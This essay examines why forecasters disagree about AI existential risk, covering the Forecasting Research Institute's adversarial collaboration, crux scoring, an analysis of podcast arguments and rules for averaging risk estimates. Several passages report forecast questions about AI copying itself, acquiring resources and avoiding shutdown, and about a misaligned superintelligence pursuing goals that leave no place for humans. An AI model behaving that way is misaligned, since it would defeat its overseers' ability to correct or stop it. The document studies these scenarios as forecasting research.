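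Earlier forecasts for AGI have also made some combinations of beliefs easier to hold. Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into three types. One expects larger versions of current systems to produce AGI by the early 2030s, another expects AGI to require new methods, and the "economic skeptics" expect slow effects on the economy whenever AGI arrives. They call these types "idealized points along a spectrum, not rigid categories". Someone who expects AGI soon may still expect a gradual takeoff, and even a rapid takeoff could happen inside AI companies long before the wider economy changes. They also note that people with similar training who work at the same organization and see the same data often disagree about timelines and risk. The typology is based on a literature review, so it does not measure how common each combination is.

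### A study that could settle the question

A study could settle whether beliefs about AI risk fall into groups if it asked every participant the same questions about timelines, takeoff, alignment difficulty and overall risk. It should also ask about the premises behind those answers, such as whether intelligence has a simple core and whether AI can overcome obstacles to its own adoption. Participants should be a random sample of one population, such as published AI researchers. An adversarial collaboration would make a continuous population look divided because it deliberately recruits concerned and skeptical people.

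The number of questions matters as much as the number of people. Suppose there are two equally large groups, answers are independent within each group, and the correlation between any two answers is 0.25. The groups' averages on each question are only 1.15 standard deviations apart, too close to produce two peaks. Adding up five answers, after reversing the scores for opposite statements, increases the gap to 2.6 standard deviations. The totals then have two peaks, but the lowest point between them is still 84% as high as the peaks, a dip too shallow to see reliably in a sample as small as Field's. With ten questions, the gap is 3.7 standard deviations and the lowest point is only 38% as high as the peaks, which a sample of 1,000 people would show clearly. If opinions instead followed a normal curve along a single scale, the totals would have one peak however many questions there were.

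Participants should answer some questions again a few weeks later, because random error weakens correlations. If half the variation in each answer were error, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. Participants should also be able to give small risks as odds, such as one in 10,000, so that fewer answers are rounded to zero. The researchers could then compare models with groups, scales or both by testing which best predicts answers they had held back.

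The Forecasting Research Institute could start by matching each expert's predicted date for AGI in its existing data to their risk estimates under slow and rapid progress. With 339 experts, it could measure the correlation to within about 0.1. It would then need to add questions about takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and repeat them after major advances in AI, to find out whether people's answers change together or one at a time.

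## What the concerned and the skeptical disagree about

Surveys can show how much people disagree about AI risk, but not what would lead them to agree. If concerned and skeptical people disagree about a few facts, such as whether AI will soon be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, a few parameters can represent the disagreement. If they disagree about how to predict the future, those parameters will miss the cause, and separate worldviews may describe it better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which kind of disagreement it was by having the two sides work together.

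### From a tournament to a collaboration

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They discussed their forecasts and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

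Critics thought that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful skeptics. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results, and an article in *Risk Analysis* followed in 2025.

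The project had 22 participants, 11 in each camp. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and held one-on-one video calls, most of them moderated, with members of the other camp.

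The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned camp's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

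For comparison, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had been through the process whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. In the AI project, 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typo, so they were willing to reconsider, but the changes were small.

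### How recruitment made two camps

The institute recruited people whose risk estimates were below 1% or above 10%, which guaranteed two separate groups, much like the selective sampling in Toffalini and colleagues' simulation. In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about 8 times the superforecasters'. In the collaboration, the concerned camp's median estimate started at 250 times the skeptics', on only a slightly different question.

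The individual forecasts seem to fall less clearly into two clusters than the medians suggest. At the end, the most worried skeptic's forecast was 2% and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4%. The skeptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, while the two camps' medians differed by a factor of about 170. In log-odds, the widest gap between neighboring forecasts separates the two lowest skeptics from the other 20 people. Only four people finished between 1% and 10%, but the institute had set out to recruit people outside that range, so this count is not evidence of how common such views are in general.

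Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible sources of the disagreement: poor engagement with the other side, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in outlook that go beyond AI.

### Whether they understood each other

There is moderate evidence that poor engagement with the arguments doesn't explain the disagreement. Besides debating, the skeptics read about AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists were similar. Both included, for example, the arguments that killing everyone is hard and that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI.

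A reader who compared the lists in a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the skeptics had left out the concerned camp's claim that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith. But the report quotes only one concerned participant who gave this argument in the survey, so its absence from the skeptics' list is weak evidence that the skeptics misunderstood the concerned camp. Participants also had mixed opinions of each other. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned camp and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were not.

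### What could change their minds by 2030

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Nearly all concern events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the risk if the answer was no.

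They first scored how much a crux would change one person's estimate. The average change is always zero for a consistent forecaster, because possible rises and falls cancel out, so the score has to measure the size of the changes. If *p* is the person's current estimate, *c* the probability of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and a no, then

score = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

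where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the answer leaves the estimate unchanged, and grows with the size of the change. The score can be expressed as a percentage of the score for a perfect question, one that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On this scale, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about six times as much as a move from 15% to 18%.

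Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. This person would raise their estimate of the risk to 28% if AI gained this ability by then, and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The question of whether AI will gain this ability scores 2.1%, about as well as some of the concerned camp's best cruxes. For the single question most useful to each participant, the median score is 5.3% in the concerned camp and 9.5% among the skeptics.

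The second score measures how much a crux would narrow the gap between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For this question, the pair with the median score were participants whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

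| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. To weight these outcomes, the researchers combined the two people's probabilities of a yes into a single probability of 22%. The expected gap is then about 1 percentage point smaller. On the logarithmic scale they used to rank the questions, the crux closes 5.35% of the disagreement.

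The arithmetic shows what a good crux needs. Yael's current 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes. Yael therefore expects no convergence at all. The expected fall in Yael's estimate comes entirely from replacing 31.5% with 22%, and equals the difference between those probabilities multiplied by the difference between the two conditional estimates:

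(0.222 − 0.315) × (30.5 − 19.4) = −1.0 percentage points

So a crux closes a large gap only if people disagree strongly about the answer and the answer matters greatly to their estimates of the risk. If they also agreed on what the risk would be given each answer, the crux would close almost the whole gap. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical pair who put the risk at 1% and 40% only because they disagree about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth by 2030. That question would close 99.3% of their disagreement. A single parameter could represent a dispute like that, but the project found no question that would close nearly as much.

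Here are the medians for four of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned, skeptics) | Concerned camp's risk after yes, no | Skeptics' risk after yes, no | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% | 5.35% |
| The computation needed to match the best AI on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23.1% | 0.30%, 0.10% | 1.43% |
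| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% | 0.57% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% | −10.33% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be consistent.)

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its quick and longer versions. But even if everyone knew the answer, the concerned camp's median would be at least 25 times the skeptics'. Most of the expected convergence comes from the possibility that the answer is no, which would make the concerned camp slightly less worried. A yes would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, but they thought that answer very unlikely.

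The negative figure in the last row means that resolving the question would be expected to increase the disagreement between the camps. Concerned participants would be much less worried if the alignment researchers became less worried, and somewhat more worried if they didn't. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question would not change their estimates either way. Each camp's own best crux for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. It is still hard to represent with a parameter, because one camp treats it as evidence and the other considers it almost irrelevant.

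The low scores do not prove that the camps have different outlooks. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, so most skeptics had to expect small changes. The participants may also have missed better questions. Nobody asked them how they would respond to several surprises together, and resolving a group of related cruxes might close much more of the gap than resolving any one of them.

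The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Concerned participants were asked to estimate the risk if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project, partly because of how policymakers and the public responded to AI.

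### Agreement over a thousand years

The two camps were much closer on several longer-term questions. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned camp 88%, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They could still disagree about how soon that would happen.

Both groups also gave similar probabilities for serious harm from AI over the next thousand years. The question covered human extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

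| When the first such harm occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The concerned camp's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is about 170 times the skeptics'. The ratio falls to less than 5 for any of these harms by 2100, and to 1.3 over the whole thousand years. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the participants into those who think AI will go badly and those who think it will go well. Some skeptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said the same policies were warranted whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

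But the totals combine so many harms that the camps look closer than they are on any single one. Nearly all of the skeptics' 7.6% for this century came from very low well-being and the loss of half the population, and they gave extinction less than 0.1%. The concerned camp gave 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction and another 3% to AI causing it by accident.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The concerned camp's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected that many tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly and that adoption would be delayed. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with the concerned camp's 4%. In a risk model,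 this is mostly a disagreement about takeoff. The camps also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead it to kill people, which is part of alignment difficulty.

The two camps disagreed sharply about the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070, but each camp was divided over whether such growth would make a catastrophe more likely. The concerned camp's median estimate was 43%, the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic's estimate was below the lowest concerned estimate. Five people in each camp thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, while six concerned participants and two skeptics thought it would make one less likely. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. A model with one pessimistic and one optimistic worldview could include only one view of this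 growth for each camp.

### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that the camps' outlooks differed on more than AI. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions built on long chains of theory usually fail. They said extinction would require many things to go wrong. Concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. They thought that survival would require many things to go right, and that past rates of change are a poor guide to something so new.

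This is the most direct support for treating the camps as worldviews, but it comes mainly from the researchers' interpretation of the discussions. One commenter on the institute's summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, that trust doesn't reflect a general outlook. Another commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because the historical evidence favors the opposite prediction, which would mean that the style of argument follows from the conclusion.

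Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. This weakly suggests that the two groups differ in general outlook and also disagree about AI in particular. It could also mean that people who believe a risk is serious are more likely to become experts on it.

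### Sorting the arguments by type

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to look for the sources of disagreement in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many guests from AI and other sciences. They first released the paper in December 2025 and substantially revised it in September 2026.

Their system has two models analyze each guest's remarks independently and a third combine the results. It identifies each conclusion about AI and the premises behind it, including premises that the guest seems to assume without stating. It then labels every premise as one of five types:

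- factual, about what is true now or was true in the past
- forecast, about what will happen
- causal, about what leads to what
- evaluative, about what is good or bad
- definitional, about what a word means

On existential risk, the system found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. It paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. It searched those pairs for premises that could not both be true. It labeled a disagreement "root" if it did not depend on any other, and "derivative" if settling another one would remove it.

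For example, the system compared LeCun, who thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development, with Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. It found three underlying disagreements, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of people inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Four other disagreements followed from the one about gradual improvement.

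| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Speakers cited facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Causes and forecasts made up two thirds of the roots of their disagreements. This fits the collaboration, where both camps considered extinction terrible but disagreed about how AI would develop.

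A model with separate parameters can easily represent different forecasts by using different dates or speeds. Different causal beliefs are harder. For example, one person may think capable AI will seek power whatever its goals, while another thinks it will have only the drives its designers give it. They disagree about which variables affect which, and adding a yes-or-no parameter for that question would again produce a mixture.

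About a third of all the disagreements were derivative, which is direct evidence that beliefs about AI risk are connected. Pairs with any disagreement had an average of 1.7 roots. Each comparison covers only one argument from each speaker, usually with a handful of premises, so this low average doesn't show that only a few questions separate the two sides.

The system sorted the arguments into 38 causal mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other. The leading pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers. Ten optimistic speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. The first claim is about timelines and the second is about alignment, so a single optimistic worldview would group together people who may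 have little in common.

The method also limits what the study can show about the number of camps. Koçak and colleagues compared only optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and left out 16 neutral ones, so the analysis assumes two sides from the start. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in public may differ from their private reasons. The interviews run from 2018 to 2026, so two guests can appear to disagree about a forecast partly because one spoke years earlier, when AI was much less capable.

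Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for 30 speakers and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They had checked an earlier version of the system on the same 30 speakers, so this was not a fresh test. The check also covered only the extraction of arguments, so errors in deciding which premises conflict could still change the shares in the table. The low share for values also depends on the models' guesses, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated.

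### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's near-term questions now have answers. The experts had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had radically underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

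The experts were less wrong about the olympiad, which is some evidence for their view of the speed of progress. But both groups erred in the same direction, much as all of Cotra's anchors shared one mistaken growth rate. The result also has limited bearing on the dispute between the 2023 camps, who thought powerful AI by 2100 was almost equally likely and disagreed mainly about what it would do. The METR question, their best crux, has a deadline of December 31, 2030.

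## How to average worldviews when the pessimistic one dominates the mean

When a forecaster takes both the concerned and the skeptical camps seriously, their risk estimates can differ by such a large factor that the ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the higher one. In the three-step example, the mean risk is 10.9%, and 93% of that comes from the pessimistic worldview (weight 0.2, risk 50.4%), even though the optimistic one (weight 0.8, risk 1%) has four times the weight.

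Doubling the pessimistic worldview's weight raises the mean to 20.8%, while doubling the optimistic worldview's risk raises it only to 11.7%. Even if the optimists were certain there was no risk, the mean would be 10.1%. At a weight of only 2%, the pessimistic worldview would still supply half the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on whether the pessimists deserve a weight of 10% or 20%, and very little on whether the optimists' figure should be 1% or 0.1%.

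This happens because the mean of a small and a large probability depends mostly on the large one. If the forecaster averages the probabilities of survival instead, the mean is 89.1%, and the optimistic worldview accounts for 89% of it.

### Three summaries of the same estimates

Besides the mean, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds and the median. With estimates *p*ₖ and weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1, the three work as follows:

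- **Mean:** Take the usual weighted average, Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** Convert each estimate into odds, *p*ₖ/(1 − *p*ₖ), raise them to the power *w*ₖ and multiply the results. If the product is *O*, the probability is *O*/(1 + *O*). This is the same as averaging the log-odds.
- **Median:** Put the estimates in order and take the one at which the weights, added up from the lowest estimate, pass one half.

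In the example, the odds are 1.016 for the pessimistic worldview and 0.0101 for the optimistic one. Their weighted geometric mean is 1.016^0.2 × 0.0101^0.8 = 0.0254, or a probability of 2.5%. If the weights represent ten people, two pessimists and eight optimists, the median is 1%.

| Summary | Original figures | Pessimistic weight 0.4 | Optimistic risk 2% | Optimistic risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
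| Mean | 10.9% | 20.8% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.01% |

The mean is the chance of catastrophe for someone who thinks one of the worldviews is right and treats each one's weight as its probability of being right. The geometric mean of odds is a compromise between opinions, in which a move from 1% to 0.01% counts about as much as a move from 50% to 1%. The median is what the person in the middle believes, however extreme the others are.

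### When the weights are probabilities

If the worldviews are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, the mean follows from the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(pessimistic) × P(catastrophe given pessimistic) + P(optimistic) × P(catastrophe given optimistic)

Anyone who accepts the four numbers on the right has to accept 10.9% on the left. Someone who gives 2.5% instead contradicts their own weights.

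Decisions based on expected value also need the arithmetic mean. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk but have drawbacks as bad as a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. It would lower the risk by 5.04 percentage points if the pessimistic worldview is right and by 0.1 points if the optimistic one is. The weighted average is 1.09 points, so the safeguard is worth adopting. Someone who used the geometric mean would expect a reduction of only 0.25 points and reject it.

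Another advantage of the mean is that it doesn't depend on how finely the forecaster divides up the uncertainty. The forecaster could report a single estimate of 10.9%, the two worldviews, or a list of possible futures in each of which catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The mean is 10.9% in all three cases. The median falls from 10.9% to 1% to zero. The geometric mean of odds falls from 10.9% to 2.5% and is undefined in the third case, because the odds of a certain event are infinite.

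One objection to the mean is that its weights are often head counts, which depend on whom the researchers invited. If two of ten people in a survey are pessimists, that doesn't give pessimism a 20% chance of being right. One extreme view can also determine most of the mean. If one person in 100 is certain of catastrophe and the other 99 put the risk at one in a million, the mean is about 1%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a minority with high estimates raised the mean to about three times the median.

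These are good objections to using head counts as weights, but they don't justify replacing the mean with another formula. A forecaster who thinks the one person claiming certainty is probably mistaken should give that person's view a weight far below 1%, then take the mean.

### Sevilla's case for averaging odds

The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. He argues in part that the arithmetic mean loses information in very low estimates. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an event at 10%, and another, who has inside knowledge, puts it at one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the second expert says one in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

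Sevilla also cites a 2014 study of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. A reader then tested the methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. The reader used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122.

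His theoretical argument is about new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that an observation is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, so everyone should double their odds. The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the group averages before or after doubling, but the mean with fixed weights doesn't. In the three-step example, doubling the odds of the 10.9% mean gives 19.6%, while doubling each worldview's odds and then averaging gives only 15.0%.

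*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the opposite rule. If one expert says 1% and another 10%, and nobody knows which to trust, its rule gives the mean, 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. Its author replied to Sevilla that the weights shouldn't stay fixed, because the observation is also evidence about whom to trust. The calculation supports this reply. The observation is more probable under the pessimistic worldview, so that worldview's weight should rise from 20% to 27%. The mean of the doubled estimates is then 19.6%, the same as before.

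The critic also argued that the forecasters in the 2014 study were underconfident, which favors any method that gives more extreme answers. Sevilla tested this by pushing both kinds of average toward 0% or 100% by whatever amount worked best on the Metaculus questions. The two averages then had identical Brier scores, but the geometric mean still did better on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

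Eric Neyman, who has studied how to combine forecasts, explained why the best average depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%. Under the Brier score, the forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over copying one of them at random is their mean, 30%. Under the logarithmic score, it is the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 25%. Neither score measures how much harm a wrong decision about AI would do.

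Averaging odds has another problem when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose one expert assigns probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% to three outcomes, and another assigns 10%, 80% and 10%. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each outcome gives 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 100%. But this raises the third outcome to 15%, although both experts put it at 10%. A forecaster who splits the risk from AI among several causes would run into this problem.

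The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the geometric mean can lead to bad decisions. In one of his examples, a person chooses between 10 units of value for certain and a gamble that pays 500, and two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 units if the person uses the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, but only about 5 with the geometric mean. If the second expert said 0.0000001%, a person using the geometric mean would reject the gamble even if the prize were 1,000 times larger. That seems wrong if the first expert has a decent chance of being right.

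Ord doesn't think averaging probabilities is always right either. Suppose two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years. Someone who trusts them equally should expect it to last 505 years. Averaging the annual probabilities first gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. It is safer to calculate the quantity the decision depends on under each worldview, then average the results.

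In a third example, three players each receive one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Two players look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, even though any average of their estimates is 50%. The right way to combine estimates depends on what each person knows and how much of that the others also know.

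Sevilla later accepted an exception to his rule. He recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the geometric mean for experts who have already taken everything into account. The worldviews in a mixture have mutually exclusive assumptions, so on Sevilla's advice the forecaster in the three-step example should report the ordinary mean, 10.9%. The geometric mean makes more sense for ten people who have heard one another's arguments and are all estimating the same thing.

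### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the health economist Froolow applied the geometric mean of odds to AI risk in the essay "Dissolving AI Risk". The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that offered prizes for changing its estimates. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if AGI were built. Froolow's headline figure for an out-of-control AGI was 1.6%.

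Froolow got this figure as follows:

1. Ask 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to give a probability for each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises and assuming that AGI exists.
2. For each step, pick one person's answer at random, so that the six answers can come from six different people.
3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at the distribution of the results.

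About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Their mean was 9.65%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Froolow points out that high and low answers do not cancel out in a product. Four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to only 1.3%. One low answer makes the whole risk low, so a high risk needs high answers at every step.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the universe seems to have room for so many. Froolow explains the method with an example from Scott Alexander. If God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so the average is a poor guide to whether any exist.

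One reader objected that the Fermi argument doesn't carry over to AI risk, because it replaces an average number with a probability, and a risk estimate is already a probability. If the coin decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 18%, so the mean isn't misleading. Froolow's 1.6% can describe a typical simulated world, but it can't be the probability of catastrophe, because the same results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points. Froolow replied that both averages were defensible and that the distribution was the essay's main point.

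The other main criticism is that the method's second step treats the answers as independent. A reader imagined two respondents, Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the simulation mixes their answers, most of its results combine answers from both, and the mean falls to 2.6%. This is the same mistake as averaging each step across worldviews and then multiplying, which turned 10.9% into 4.1% in the three-step example.

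Froolow had acknowledged in the essay that the method was "incredibly brittle" to correlations. After the criticism, Froolow also calculated the results with each person's six answers kept together:

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Froolow thought the difference was too small to invalidate the approach. That is reasonable for the geometric mean, which mixing barely affects (it falls from 2.5% to 2.2% in the three-step example), but mixing cuts the ordinary mean nearly in half. With answers kept together, the survey's ordinary mean is 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. Mixing the answers and taking the geometric mean gives 1.6%, lower by a factor of almost 11. On a log scale, about three quarters of that drop comes from the choice of average and the rest from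 the mixing.

Like the mean, the geometric mean can depend on a few extreme answers, but very low answers affect it most. At a reader's request, Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. A single answer of zero would have made the geometric mean zero, so Froolow changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. The result depends partly on that choice.

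The simulation also treats disagreement between people as if it were a range of possible worlds. Someone who thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible might answer 50%, and the survey would not show that they think we may already live in a safe world.

Froolow is right that a mean can hide useful information. Suppose that halting AI development would remove the whole risk but do as much harm as a 15% chance of catastrophe. At a mean risk of 10.9%, halting isn't worth it. But if research could first reveal which worldview is right, people could halt only if the pessimistic one was. That would leave them 35.4 percentage points better off in a fifth of cases, an average gain of 7.1 points that the mean alone doesn't show.

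### The dispute over earthquake hazard

Earthquake scientists have argued about the same question for decades. They estimate the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level, and they rarely have enough data to tell which model is right. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) describes the standard solution, a logic tree. Each branching point is a choice between models or between values of a parameter, and a panel of experts gives each option a weight. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of a complete model. The mean hazard is the weighted average of all the complete models' estimates, so it is a mixture like the ones above, often with many more components.

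Severe branches can dominate this mean too. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which shows results from a 2023 US hazard model, warns that the average "can be dominated by outlier branches". To show where this happens, one map gives the percentile of the distribution at which the mean falls, and another gives the ratio of the mean to the median. In the three-step example, the mean is higher than the estimate with 80% of the weight and is 10.9 times the median.

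American agencies have used both the median and the mean. In the early 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a median probability of one in 100,000 a year to set its reference level for the earthquake shaking a nuclear plant must withstand. The US Geological Survey built its 1996 national maps from mean hazard curves, as it explains in *Open-File Report 96-532*.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro argue in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* (2005) that anyone who needs a single figure for a decision should always use the mean rather than a fractile, such as the median or the 85th percentile. They point out that the mean fits cost-benefit analysis and existing safety goals. The mean has since become the nearly universal choice, according to a textbook that Zanetti quotes.

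In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva disagree with the claim that "the mean hazard is the hazard". In their example, Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random before every toss, and then one of his coins at random, heads comes up 54% of the time in the long run. But if they toss the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues think earthquake hazard is like the second case, so they prefer to report the whole distribution. They also warn that scientists who test only the mean against observations may reject reliable models.

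For a single toss, though, the probability of heads is 54% in both cases. The chance of ten heads in a row is 0.2% if someone picks a new coin for each toss, but 2.7% if they keep the same coin. So the mean is the right figure for a bet on one event, but predicting a series of related events requires the distribution. The objection is weaker for AI risk than for earthquakes because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. It still applies to the steps that lead to a catastrophe, because they all depend on which worldview is correct.

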